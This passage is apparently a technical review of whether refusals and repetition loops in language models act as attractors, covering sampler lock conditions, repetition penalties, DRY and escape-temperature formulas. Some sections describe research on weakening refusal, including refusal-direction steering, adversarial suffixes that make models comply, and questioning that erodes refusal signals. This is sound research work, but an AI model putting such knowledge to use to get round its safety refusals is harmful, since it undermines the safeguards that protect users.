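# How out-of-distribution tokens affect refusals and repetition loops in language models

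## Refusals, repetition loops and what it means to call them attractors

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. In a repetition loop, the model produces the same span of text over and over, often until it reaches its length limit. In a refusal, a model trained for safety declines a request, usually with a stock phrase. Both patterns tend to continue once they begin, but experimenters have seen both end abruptly after a small disturbance, such as a few strange words. Researchers have therefore called them attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The term has an exact meaning, and whether it fits these patterns depends on how a model produces text.

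### From scores to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that still serves in many experiments, at about 50,000 tokens. The prompt and the text generated so far make up the context. From the context the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$, the sampler picks $y$ with probability

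$$P_T(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Take just two candidate tokens, with logits 5 and 3. At $T=1$ the leader gets 88% of the probability, at $T=0.5$ it gets 98%, and at $T=2$ only 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters. In a repetition loop, the difference between the token that continues the loop and its strongest rival is the logit gap, and the mathematics of leaving a loop starts from it.

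Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With $p=0.9$, it keeps both tokens in the example at $T=1$, because the top token's 88% is less than 90%. At $T=0.5$ it keeps only the top token, whose probability becomes exactly one. As long as the token that continues a loop is the only one kept, sampling cannot end the loop.

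The model then adds the chosen token to the context and runs again on the longer text. This feedback makes loops possible, because a phrase the model has just produced twice is now part of the input it uses to predict the next token.

Inside the network, each token position has its own vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The numbers in it at a given layer are activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ at position $i$ as

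$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term brings in information from the current and earlier positions. The second term, a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into the logits for the next token.

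### Refusal and the refusal direction

A chat model wraps each message in chat-template tokens, fixed formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is. Some come between the user's request and the reply. They carry no content, but researchers who study refusal often examine them because they are the last positions the network processes before it produces the first word of an answer.

Developers first train a model to predict a large body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The resulting refusals are highly uniform. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares the first tokens of refusals and compliant answers in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The large majority of Llama's refusals begin with "I", and the large majority of Qwen's begin with "I" or "As". Almost no compliant answers begin that way. Llama's most often begin with "The" (31%)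 or "To" (28%). Researchers call safety alignment shallow if safety training changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens.

Refusal also leaves a trace in the activations. Arditi and colleagues ran models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations of each set at the same layer and the same template position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two means:

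$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with a mean of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), where the second coordinate is zero because it is the same in both means. The researchers calculated such differences at different layers and positions, then chose one of the resulting vectors for each of 13 chat models. Adding this vector to a model's activations while it runs, which is called steering, made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga.

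Calling this "the refusal direction" is a useful simplification. The two sets differ in the harmfulness of the request as well as in the reply, so the formula does not fully isolate refusal. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this work, describes later experiments that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for eleven kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities.

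### What an attractor is

A pendulum clock illustrates most of the vocabulary. When the pendulum hangs still, it is at a fixed point, a state that the rule of motion leaves unchanged. If someone gives it a good push, it swings, and the mechanism replaces the energy lost to friction. The pendulum then follows a periodic orbit, repeating the same sequence of positions and speeds every second or two. If someone brushes the swinging pendulum with a finger, it recovers its usual swing within a few beats, but if they stop it with a hand, it hangs still until somebody starts it again.

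Resting and ticking are both attractors of the clock, because nearby states flow towards them. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points from which the system settles into it. A weak push leaves the clock in the basin of rest, while a firm one moves it into the basin of ticking. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down would stay put in principle, but the slightest touch makes it fall instead of returning to balance.

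If $F$ is the rule that takes each state to the next, a fixed point satisfies $F(u)=u$, and a state on an orbit of period $k$ comes back after $k$ applications of $F$. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The definition assumes a self-contained system, with no outside input that varies over time, and "eventually" implies that the rule can go on acting indefinitely. Noise can throw a system out of an attractor, but Khona and Fiete still use the term for noisy systems in which states near the attractor tend to flow towards it and stay close for long periods.

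### Two processes, one word

Researchers have used the term "attractor" to describe both how activations change from layer to layer as a language model computes a single token, and how text develops as the model runs repeatedly to generate one token after another.

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) uses "attractor" to describe what happens across a model's layers. Activations from differently worded prompts about the same subject, such as the Python programming language, appear to collapse into a common region at some layer. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also work across layers. They pass a circle of activations through a few layers and measure where those layers squeeze neighbouring points together and where they pull them apart. Activations from real text sit in squeezed regions,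 separated by ridges where points are pulled apart. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two squeezed regions along the refusal direction, one with activations from refusals and one with activations from compliant replies. Other researchers use the term "activation plateau" for a region around a natural activation in which small changes barely affect the output. Squeezing over a few layers is a weaker property than a basin of attraction in the textbook sense, which requires all points in the basin to end in the same state.

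Repetition loops develop as text grows. So do the slower patterns that Kaplanski (2026) studied in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* by feeding a model's output back to it as new input for 30 rounds. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* applies the word "attractor" to whole conversations between models, some of which lock into two-step exchanges of empty assistant courtesies.

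*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) shows the problem with mixing the two processes. It defines its basins among the activations at one layer and treats each generated token as a step from one activation vector to the next, but then attributes the recovery of disturbed states to later layers. The definition relies on a map from each activation vector to the one at the next position, and that map is incomplete because attention also reads from every earlier position.

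A refusal might persist because of activations the network computed before the first word, because the words "I cannot" are already in the context and make further refusal likely, or both. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) concludes that in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the activations and the written reasoning jointly maintain the refusal signal.

The strict definition of an attractor fits neither the forward pass nor text generation exactly. As Farid points out, a forward pass lasts between 6 and about 100 layers, so it has no long run in which to settle. Each layer also has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. Text generation follows the same rule throughout and can run for thousands of steps, but its true state is the whole context, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. Even under greedy decoding, which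 involves no randomness, a loop is periodic only if one looks at the recent tokens and ignores how many came before.

Researchers can make the strict definition of an attractor apply by changing the system. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that repeatedly refine a whole passage at once. When the feedback rule was applied 200 times with the rest of the system frozen, the relative change per step fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, which is numerical evidence of a fixed point in the simplified feedback loop. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, replaced the sampled token with a probability-weighted blend of tokens, which makes generation a smooth map. Text can repeat exactly even when the underlying state is not periodic. In one steered run, the most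 probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps while the underlying state was chaotic, with the distance between nearby states growing by roughly 10% per step.

### Three signs to look for

The looser term "attractor-like state" avoids these difficulties. It means a pattern with three testable properties: the pattern persists, the system returns to it after small disturbances, and the system leaves it abruptly after larger ones.

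Persistence is the easiest sign of an attractor to observe, but also the weakest evidence for one. Khona and Fiete warn that a system can look settled because its input holds it in place, and they ask whether the pattern survives when that input is removed. Most experiments on refusal don't test this, because the harmful request stays in the context throughout the reply. The model may keep refusing only because it is still responding to that request.

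Return after a small push is stronger evidence of an attractor. Here escape means the first departure from the state, and return means falling back into it. A loop that breaks for ten tokens and then resumes has escaped and returned, but an experiment that stops counting at the first new word would record only the escape. In some systems, return can happen without an attractor. Khona and Fiete note that a one-way network with no feedback can erase disturbances quickly if it funnels many inputs into few outputs. The layers of a language model also form a one-way network during each forward pass.

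An abrupt switch past a threshold is the most distinctive of the three. In an example Khona and Fiete describe, a mouse waits about a second to make one of two movements, and activity in a premotor area of its brain drifts towards one of two patterns. When experimenters disturb that activity, it either recovers or jumps to the opposite pattern, and after a jump the mouse makes the wrong movement. If refusals and loops behave likewise, weak disturbances should do almost nothing and stronger ones should flip the outcome. An effect that grew in proportion to the disturbance would count against calling them attractors.

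This last test can be wrong in either direction when it relies on generated text. Different prompts may have different thresholds, so an average over many prompts can rise smoothly even if each prompt switches sharply. Greedy decoding can also produce a sharp switch where there is no basin. When two logits are nearly tied, a tiny change in one reverses the choice of token, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. It therefore helps to look at the logits or activations as well as the text.

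Under Kaplanski's checklist for loops of fed-back text, a loop type counts as attractor-like if it passes at least three of four tests. The first is that its final cluster of texts can be predicted from an earlier state with at least 70% accuracy. The second is that it revisits or lingers in its states clearly more than a comparison set does. The third is that the result holds under at least two of three ways of converting text to vectors. The fourth is that the loop shows contraction, re-entry or collapse. Kaplanski presents the label as a summary of measurements and does not claim that the model contains a classical attractor.

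### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

People who report that strange input ends a loop or a refusal often call that input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. They use the term for at least four different things.

- Rare tokens. Some entries in a vocabulary hardly ever occurred in training. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* offers a likely history for one famous group. The software that built the vocabulary saw certain Reddit usernames so often that it gave them tokens of their own, and later filtering then removed the comments that contained them. The network was left with tokens it had almost never processed.
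- Unlikely sequences. Every token is common, but the order is improbable. One of Kaplanski's test inputs consists of 70 English words drawn at random from a list of neutral vocabulary.
- Text absent from safety training. Fluent, ordinary prose can fall outside the conversations on which developers trained a model to behave. Two assistants talking to each other for dozens of turns are an example. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* mentions a theory that such conversations push models away from what that later training covered and back towards the habits of a raw text predictor.
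- Unnatural activations. An experimenter can write into the residual stream a vector that real text would not produce. Finlayson and colleagues drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, then measured how much the layers lengthened or shrank each one. At the best layer in each of three models, this single number ranked natural and random vectors correctly in 96.5% to 99.7% of pairs.

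A text can be ordinary in one of these senses and strange in another. A polite conversation between two chatbots contains no rare tokens or odd word order. A sentence repeated fifty times is unlike almost anything people write, yet a model caught in the loop gives each next word a very high probability. A list of random words looks bizarre, but we would have to measure the activations to know whether it moves them outside their natural range. An explanation that relies on unfamiliarity therefore needs to specify what is unfamiliar, and to which stage of training or part of the network.

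### Does strangeness do the work?

The central question about both refusals and loops is whether unfamiliar tokens end them by being unfamiliar, or through the content, position or direction of the disturbance. When a few odd tokens end a loop, their oddness may be the cause. But any interruption of that length might have ended it, or the tokens might have introduced a new topic or appeared just where the model was uncertain about the next word.

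Four conditions can separate these explanations, provided that the inserted texts match in length and position. The first is a baseline with no disturbance, which is needed because Kaplanski found that two untouched runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time through sampling alone. The second inserts random text, which is strange but carries no message. The third inserts ordinary text, and it is useful to test both prose on an unrelated subject and prose that could plausibly continue the passage. The fourth inserts optimised text, which an automated search has found to produce a chosen effect. The best-known kind is the adversarial suffix, which is added after a request to make a model comply. These suffixes often read as gibberish, so people may mistakenly attribute their effect to strangeness alone.

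If strangeness alone produces the effect, random text should work better than ordinary text, and an optimised string should work little better than a random string that is equally improbable. If content matters, prose that fits the context should work better than random words. A large gap between optimised and random strings would mean the optimised strings work because of something more specific than their strangeness. Moving the same text to another place tests whether its position matters.

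For activations, the equivalent of random text is a push in a random direction, equal in size to the push being tested. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) applies this control to 13 cases in which a user's questioning had weakened a model's internal refusal signal. A push along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of them, while a random push of the same size restored it in 1. The sample is tiny and the researchers selected the cases, but the size of the push cannot account for the difference.

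## The mathematics of leaving a repetition loop

A repetition loop can end on its own when the sampler happens to pick a token that doesn't continue it. Two papers from autumn 2026 show how to calculate how long an undisturbed loop lasts, which gives a baseline for experiments that inject text.

### The survival rule

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ask how likely a loop is to continue once it is running. While the loop continues, its context consists of the opening text, some number of complete copies of the repeated span, and part of the next copy. The network computes the same logits for the same context, so each step has its own fixed probability of continuing the loop, even though sampling is random.

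Suppose the repeated span has $L$ tokens, and let $q_{j,l}$ be the probability that the sampler picks the span's $l$-th token after $j$ complete copies. The chance of completing one more copy is the product of these probabilities along the span, and the chance of completing $m$ more, starting from $k$ copies, is a product of such products:

$$Q_j = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{j,l}, \qquad P(m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j.$$

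The rule holds for any sampler, including one that penalises earlier tokens, because the earlier tokens are known too. It also lets a researcher write out the repeated text in advance, run the network over it once and read off every probability, without waiting for the model to fall into a loop. In one check, the formula gave a survival probability of 0.786 and sampling gave 0.789, with a margin of 0.013.

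In a five-token loop where every token has a probability of 0.98, the chance of one more copy is $0.98^5$, or about 0.90. The chance of ten more copies (fifty tokens) is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. On average the model completes about nine more copies before it deviates.

Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only the loop token, so ten more copies are certain. The network's output is the same with or without top-p sampling.

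### When the sampler removes every exit

A position is locked when the sampler gives the loop's next token a probability of exactly one. Chen and Wang derive the exact condition for a lock under three common samplers. Let $q$ be the probability the network assigns to the loop token and $\tilde q$ the probability it assigns to the most likely other token.

- Top-p locks a position when $q \ge p$, provided that $p$ is above one half.
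- Min-p keeps only the tokens that are at least some fraction $\beta$ as probable as the leader. It locks when $q$ is more than $1/\beta$ times $\tilde q$, which means a logit gap above $\ln(1/\beta)$. For $\beta = 0.1$ the gap must exceed 2.3.
- Greedy decoding locks whenever the loop token is the most probable one, however narrow its lead.

Sampling from the full distribution can always leave a loop, because the softmax gives every token some positive probability. Top-p and min-p can remove every alternative to the loop's next token, but the sampler can still leave if at least one position in the loop keeps an alternative. For example, if the cutoff removes all alternatives to four tokens with a probability of 0.98 but not to a fifth with 0.85, the sampler can leave at the fifth.

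Lowering the temperature can close that exit, because it raises the leading token's share of the probability. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, a position is sure to lock once

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;\ge\; T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 2.20 at $T = 1$ and 1.54 at $T = 0.7$. The second value corresponds to $q = 0.823$, so the token with a probability of 0.85 leaves an exit at $T = 1$ but locks at $T = 0.7$. Temperature has this effect only if it is applied before tokens are discarded, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does by default. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, discards tokens first, so temperature doesn't affect whether a position locks.

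Chen and Wang tested these conditions on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. For each model they took 150 spans, mostly English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, and repeated each one up to 200 times. No span locked under plain sampling, but under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the spans, depending on the model, stayed locked at every position through the last ten repetitions. Half of the sentences had reached the threshold at every position after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Chen and Wang supplied the copies themselves, so these figures describe what happens once a text has repeated many times, not how often a model starts repeating.

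Locks only partly explain why loops continue. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each write 360 structured texts, such as tables and JSON records. With the developers' recommended samplers, 59 of Qwen's texts and 54 of Llama's looped until the 3,000-token limit. When the researchers stopped discarding tokens but kept the temperature at 0.6, no loop could lock, yet 53 and 40 texts still looped to the limit. At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 and 0. Most of these loops therefore continue because the model gives repetition such a high probability that it is unlikely to escape before the limit, even when escape is possible.

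A loop that runs for thousands of tokens under top-p sampling may persist because of the sampler rather than because the network is in an attractor. The same loop might end after a few dozen copies under plain sampling. Examining the network's logits shows which explanation is right.

### Penalties that stop growing

The usual remedy for loops is to subtract a penalty from the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty of size $d$ on the loop token lowers its log-odds, the left-hand side of the condition above, by at most $d$. If the penalty is capped at $D$, it only raises the probability at which a lock is certain. With top-p 0.9, that threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.961 for $D = 1$, 0.985 for $D = 2$ and 0.9945 for $D = 3$.

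Such a bound often isn't enough, because the log-odds the network assigns to the loop token rise with every copy. After 200 repetitions, the typical value ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975.

A repetition penalty that keeps growing is certain to end a loop if the tokens that have not yet appeared together keep some minimum share of the probability the network assigns before the penalty. These unused tokens carry no penalty, so they become more likely relative to the loop token each time its penalty increases, and the chance of another copy falls towards zero.

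Common repetition penalties differ in whether they keep growing as a loop continues. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from any token that has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance, so it grows with the loop if the software counts over the whole context. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of spans locked at the end, and a frequency penalty with the 64-token window left 56% to 99% locked. The frequency penalty over the full context left none locked. In the other model, Gemma-2-2B, the capped penalties unlocked most spans.

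A penalty that grows with each repetition also suppresses useful words that recur. On structured tasks, a full-context frequency penalty cut the average share of requested items that Llama produced from 66% to 43%. Penalties can even disturb the wording of refusals. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of 1.30 changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus" because the usual wording had already appeared, though the model still declined.

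### The DRY sampler and its gap

A sampler called DRY, for "Don't Repeat Yourself", targets loops more narrowly. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several programs for running open models now include it. DRY checks whether the most recent tokens match an earlier passage and, if they do, penalises only the token that came next in that passage. With llama.cpp's default settings, the penalty for a match of $n \ge 2$ tokens is $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$. This gives 1.4 for a three-token match and about 70 for a ten-token match, which is enough to outweigh almost any preference for the token.

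Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared DRY with other remedies on 16,566 texts from three models. They counted the steps at which the new token extended a word-for-word match of at least four tokens. DRY, which targets the token that would continue the loop, cut the share of such steps from 12.4% to 6.5%. They also tested a placebo that changed the scores at random, as often as DRY did but regardless of whether the text was repeating. With the placebo the share was 12.1%, statistically the same as with no intervention. Because the placebo was matched to DRY on how often it intervened, the result doesn't rule out that much stronger random changes would work.

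DRY is weaker in heavily formatted text because it stops matching at every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, to avoid penalising structure that should recur. Chen and Wang show that this caps the penalty. If the longest stretch between two such breakers is $g$ tokens, no match can be longer than $g-1$, and the penalty can't exceed $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,g-3}$. This cap is 4.3 for $g = 6$ and 13.1 for $g = 8$. Repeating a short record more times therefore can't raise the penalty above the cap.

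To test this, the researchers inserted a colon after every $g$ tokens of ordinary sentences. Among spans that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked under DRY at $g = 6$, but only 0.2% did at $g = 8$. The extra punctuation can't explain the result, because none of the 2,843 spans stayed locked when the researchers inserted semicolons, which do not stop DRY's matching. When six models wrote freely with DRY switched on, all 199 remaining loops had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

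Chen and Wang's solution counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, whether or not they include breakers, and raises the penalty exponentially with that count. Adding it to DRY reduced the number of structured texts with loops from 167 to 34 out of 1,800, and the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to zero.

The two groups disagree about DRY's side effects. Weidmann and colleagues found that it did not reduce reasoning accuracy in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and Wang found that it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. Accuracy returned to normal when they used the count on its own.

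### The logit gap as a barrier

Farid works out how the chance of leaving a loop depends on temperature under plain sampling. At any step of the loop, let $\Delta_y$ be the amount by which the logit of another token $y$ falls short of the loop token's. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the loop token's term gives the probability of staying:

$$p_{\text{stay}}(T) = \frac{1}{1+S(T)}, \qquad S(T) = \sum_{y} e^{-\Delta_y/T}.$$

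The probability of leaving at that step is $S/(1+S)$, which is close to $S$ when $S$ is small. As the temperature falls, every term in the sum shrinks, but the term with the smallest gap shrinks most slowly and comes to dominate. The same reasoning applies across a whole copy, where the step with the smallest gap offers the easiest exit. The probability of leaving during one copy is therefore approximately

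$$r(T) \approx m\,e^{-\Delta_{\min}/T},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest logit gap anywhere in the copy and $m$ is the number of exits that share it.

This formula is known in chemistry as the Arrhenius law, which relates the rate of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules must cross. In a loop, the barrier is the smallest logit gap. With one exit and a gap of 3.6, the formula gives a 2.7% chance of leaving per copy at $T = 1$ and 0.075% at $T = 0.5$, so halving the temperature makes leaving about 37 times less likely.

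Because of the exponential, a loop can go from almost never ending to ending almost at once over a modest range of temperatures. The formula gives some chance of leaving at every temperature above zero, so it contains no basin edge, even though a graph of the change may look like a system crossing one.

### A barrier that deepens

The gap grows as the loop continues, because each copy in the context raises the probability the network gives to the next, as Xu and colleagues measured in 2022. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes the same change in reasoning models, whose probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins and become increasingly lopsided as it repeats.

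Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If $r_c$ is the chance of leaving during copy $c$, then the chance of never leaving is the product of all the $(1-r_c)$. This product is positive only if the sum of all the $r_c$ is finite. Farid considers three kinds of growth.

- If the gap grows by at least a fixed amount with every copy, $r_c$ shrinks at least geometrically and the sum is finite. At any temperature, the model then has some chance of never leaving.
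- If the gap grows logarithmically, as $\Delta_1 + \gamma \ln c$, then $r_c$ falls in proportion to $c^{-\gamma/T}$. The sum is finite only when $T$ is below $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ is a true locking temperature.
- If the gap levels off at some value $\Delta_\infty$, $r_c$ settles at a small positive number. The loop is then certain to end eventually, but the expected wait grows like $e^{\Delta_\infty/T}$.

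To find out which case applies, Farid gave 40 short prompts to GPT-2 and to Pythia-160M, a small open model built for research, and decoded greedily for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically with a period of 22 or 23 tokens. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In Pythia, it rose from 0.47 in the second copy to 1.83 in the sixth and 2.77 in the tenth.

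A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median plateaus of 4.2 and 3.6. GPT-2's activations also settled, with the median distance between final-layer vectors one period apart falling from 51% of their typical length in the first copy to about 1% in the twelfth. The logits come directly from these vectors, so they settle too.

The evidence for a plateau is limited. A 320-token run holds only about fourteen copies of a typical loop, which makes it hard to tell a plateau from slow growth. Chen and Wang followed larger models through 200 repetitions and found that most of their curves kept rising slowly after the steep start. They measured the typical position in a span, while Farid measured the weakest one, so both results can be right. It is uncertain whether the weakest position also plateaus in larger models.

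### The temperature needed to get out

If the gap has levelled off, the formula also gives the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving $N$ copies. Setting $(1-r)^N = \tfrac12$ with a small $r$ means that $N r \approx \ln 2$. Substituting $r = m e^{-\Delta_\infty/T}$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T_{1/2}(N) \approx \frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}.$$

With the constants Farid fitted to GPT-2, $\Delta_\infty = 7.0$ and $\ln m = 10.6$, the half-survival temperature is about 0.45 for 100 copies and 0.39 for 1,000. The Pythia constants, 9.0 and 15.7, give 0.44 and 0.39. Allowing ten times as many copies lowers the temperature needed by only about 0.05. The fitted values of $\Delta_\infty$ exceed the measured gaps because at these temperatures many weaker competing tokens contribute to escape along with the strongest one.

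The formula closely matches Farid's direct calculation from all the logits. In that calculation, the median half-survival temperature of GPT-2's loops fell from 0.67 for a single copy to 0.40 for 1,024 copies. The calculation reuses the last recorded copy's chance of escape for every copy beyond the end of a recorded run, so its results for long texts assume that the gap has stopped growing.

Farid also compared the measured gaps with those implied by the slope of the escape curve at low temperature. The correlation was 0.997 in both models, with a typical error of 6% to 7%. The comparison covers only the 22 GPT-2 loops and 21 Pythia loops whose chance of escape fell below 1% in the range tested. The law follows from the softmax, so the good fit shows that the low-temperature approximation is accurate but doesn't test a separate hypothesis about the network.

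Freely sampled text was consistent with these calculations. At $T = 0.3$, 68% of GPT-2's 200-token texts and 74% of Pythia's ended in a loop. The shares fell to 27% and 48% at $T = 0.5$ and to at most 6% at $T = 0.7$. At $T = 0.9$ and above, there were no loops.

Larger models in the Pythia family had deeper loops, which are harder to leave. From 70 million to one billion parameters, the median plateau rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the half-survival temperature for 16 copies rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Larger models don't necessarily loop more often, though. In Chen and Wang's tests, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5% of texts, compared with 15.6% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

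Both theories apply only to exact repetition. When Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, at $T = 0.2$ on 18 arithmetic problems, no answer ended in an exact loop. The model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens.

### Changing the sampler or changing the context

Raising the temperature disturbs a loop by making the sampler more likely to choose a token that doesn't continue it, but leaves the context and the logits unchanged. Inserting a foreign token changes the context, so the network computes new logits at every later step. Because the experimenter chooses the inserted token, this method can interrupt even a loop that the sampler would never leave. However, the earlier copies of the repeated text remain in the context and may cause the model to return to the loop.

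Neither theory covers whether a model returns to the loop after leaving it. Chen and Wang count copies until the first deviation, and Farid calculates the chance of that deviation.

Farid's attempts to control loops show why the difference matters. He tried three methods on GPT-2 and judged the results by how much the text repeated itself and how improbable it was under a second model. With a fixed temperature, the best setting was $T = 0.8$, where 82% of texts were coherent.

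The simplest method raised the temperature whenever a loop appeared and lowered it again after one period. Starting from $T = 0.3$, this cut the share of texts that looped exactly from 68% to 6%, but the share that repeated less exactly rose from 32% to 94%. Every text was repetitive in both conditions, so the extra noise only replaced exact repetition with looser repetition.

Another method deleted the loop back to its first token, banned that token at that position and sampled again. At $T = 0.5$ it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The last method adjusted the temperature after every token, raising it when recent text repeated and lowering it when the text became too surprising. Between 21% and 83% of the resulting texts were coherent, so at best it matched the fixed temperature.

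Farid argues that these methods fail because they change the noise, while the context keeps the model in the loop. This explanation fits the temporary rise in temperature well, since that method leaves every earlier copy in place. It fits the deletion method less well, because deleting the loop does change the context. At $T = 0.5$, GPT-2 tends to write repetitive text even outside exact loops, so the low temperature may account for much of the deletion method's failure.

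Penalties that depend on the context have worked better. Chen and Wang checked whether their count only turned exact loops into near-copies. A few exact loops did become near-copies, but repetition fell overall. The share of texts with either an exact loop or mostly near-duplicate lines fell from 21.1% with DRY alone to 14.4% in Qwen3-4B, and from 26.9% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Changing the context isn't always enough either. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that act as agents and repeat a software command they have just seen fail. Telling a model not to repeat the command barely changed the probability that it would, and quoting the failed command made repetition more likely. The context had to change in a way that didn't include the failed command. *LoopGuard* (2026) instead removes the repeated text from the model's key-value cache, the stored data through which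 attention reads earlier tokens.

### How often models fall back

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, come closest to measuring how often a model loops again after a forced deviation. They separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Of the tokens that top-p keeps, let $a$ be the total probability of those that continue the loop and $e$ the total probability of those that leave it. The chance of staying for one more step is

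$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}.$$

If $e$ is zero, the chance of staying in the loop is one, which is Chen and Wang's lock. Small changes in $\rho$ matter because they compound. A 0.98 chance of staying at each step gives a 36% chance of staying for fifty steps, while 0.95 gives 8%. Lee and colleagues multiply this persistence by the risk of entry to get an upper bound on the probability of long repetition. But their formula allows for only one entry per text. If a model can fall back into a loop, each return gives it another chance of a long run.

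In one experiment, researchers had an unpruned Llama model generate 1,000 texts and found the point where each repetitive text began to loop. They replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two most likely candidates, then let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. So about 12% of the redirected texts became repetitive again under sampling, and about 41% did under greedy decoding.

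The greedy figure is more informative because, without the replacement, greedy decoding would have produced the same loop every time. The two new tokens must therefore have caused the improvement. Under sampling, some texts would have avoided the loop on a second attempt anyway, and the experiment has no control that resamples without forcing a change. The replacement tokens were already likely under the model, so unfamiliar tokens are not necessary to leave a loop, at least at its start.

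Lee and colleagues used this sensitivity to train pruned models, which have had some parameters removed to save computing power and, as a result, loop more often. One of their two methods trains the model to prefer a non-repetitive continuation at the point where a loop began. Together, the two methods reduced the share of repetitive texts generated by a pruned Llama-3.1-8B from 7.3% to 0.57%.

These rates count any later repetition, so they don't show how often a model returned to the same loop. When Chen and Wang switched on DRY, the number of loops with stretches of five tokens or fewer between breakers rose from 70 to 83, even though the total number of loops fell by more than half. They suggest that some texts that DRY kept out of one loop entered another that it could not penalise as strongly.

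Lee and colleagues intervened at the start of the loop, before many copies had accumulated. After fifty copies, the network is much more likely to continue the loop, and all fifty remain in the context after a foreign token appears. The 41% figure may therefore understate how often a model returns to a long-running loop.

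## What happens inside the network during repetition

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how a loop strengthens. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the text to a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability then rose with almost every further copy before levelling off. They called this effect self-reinforcement.

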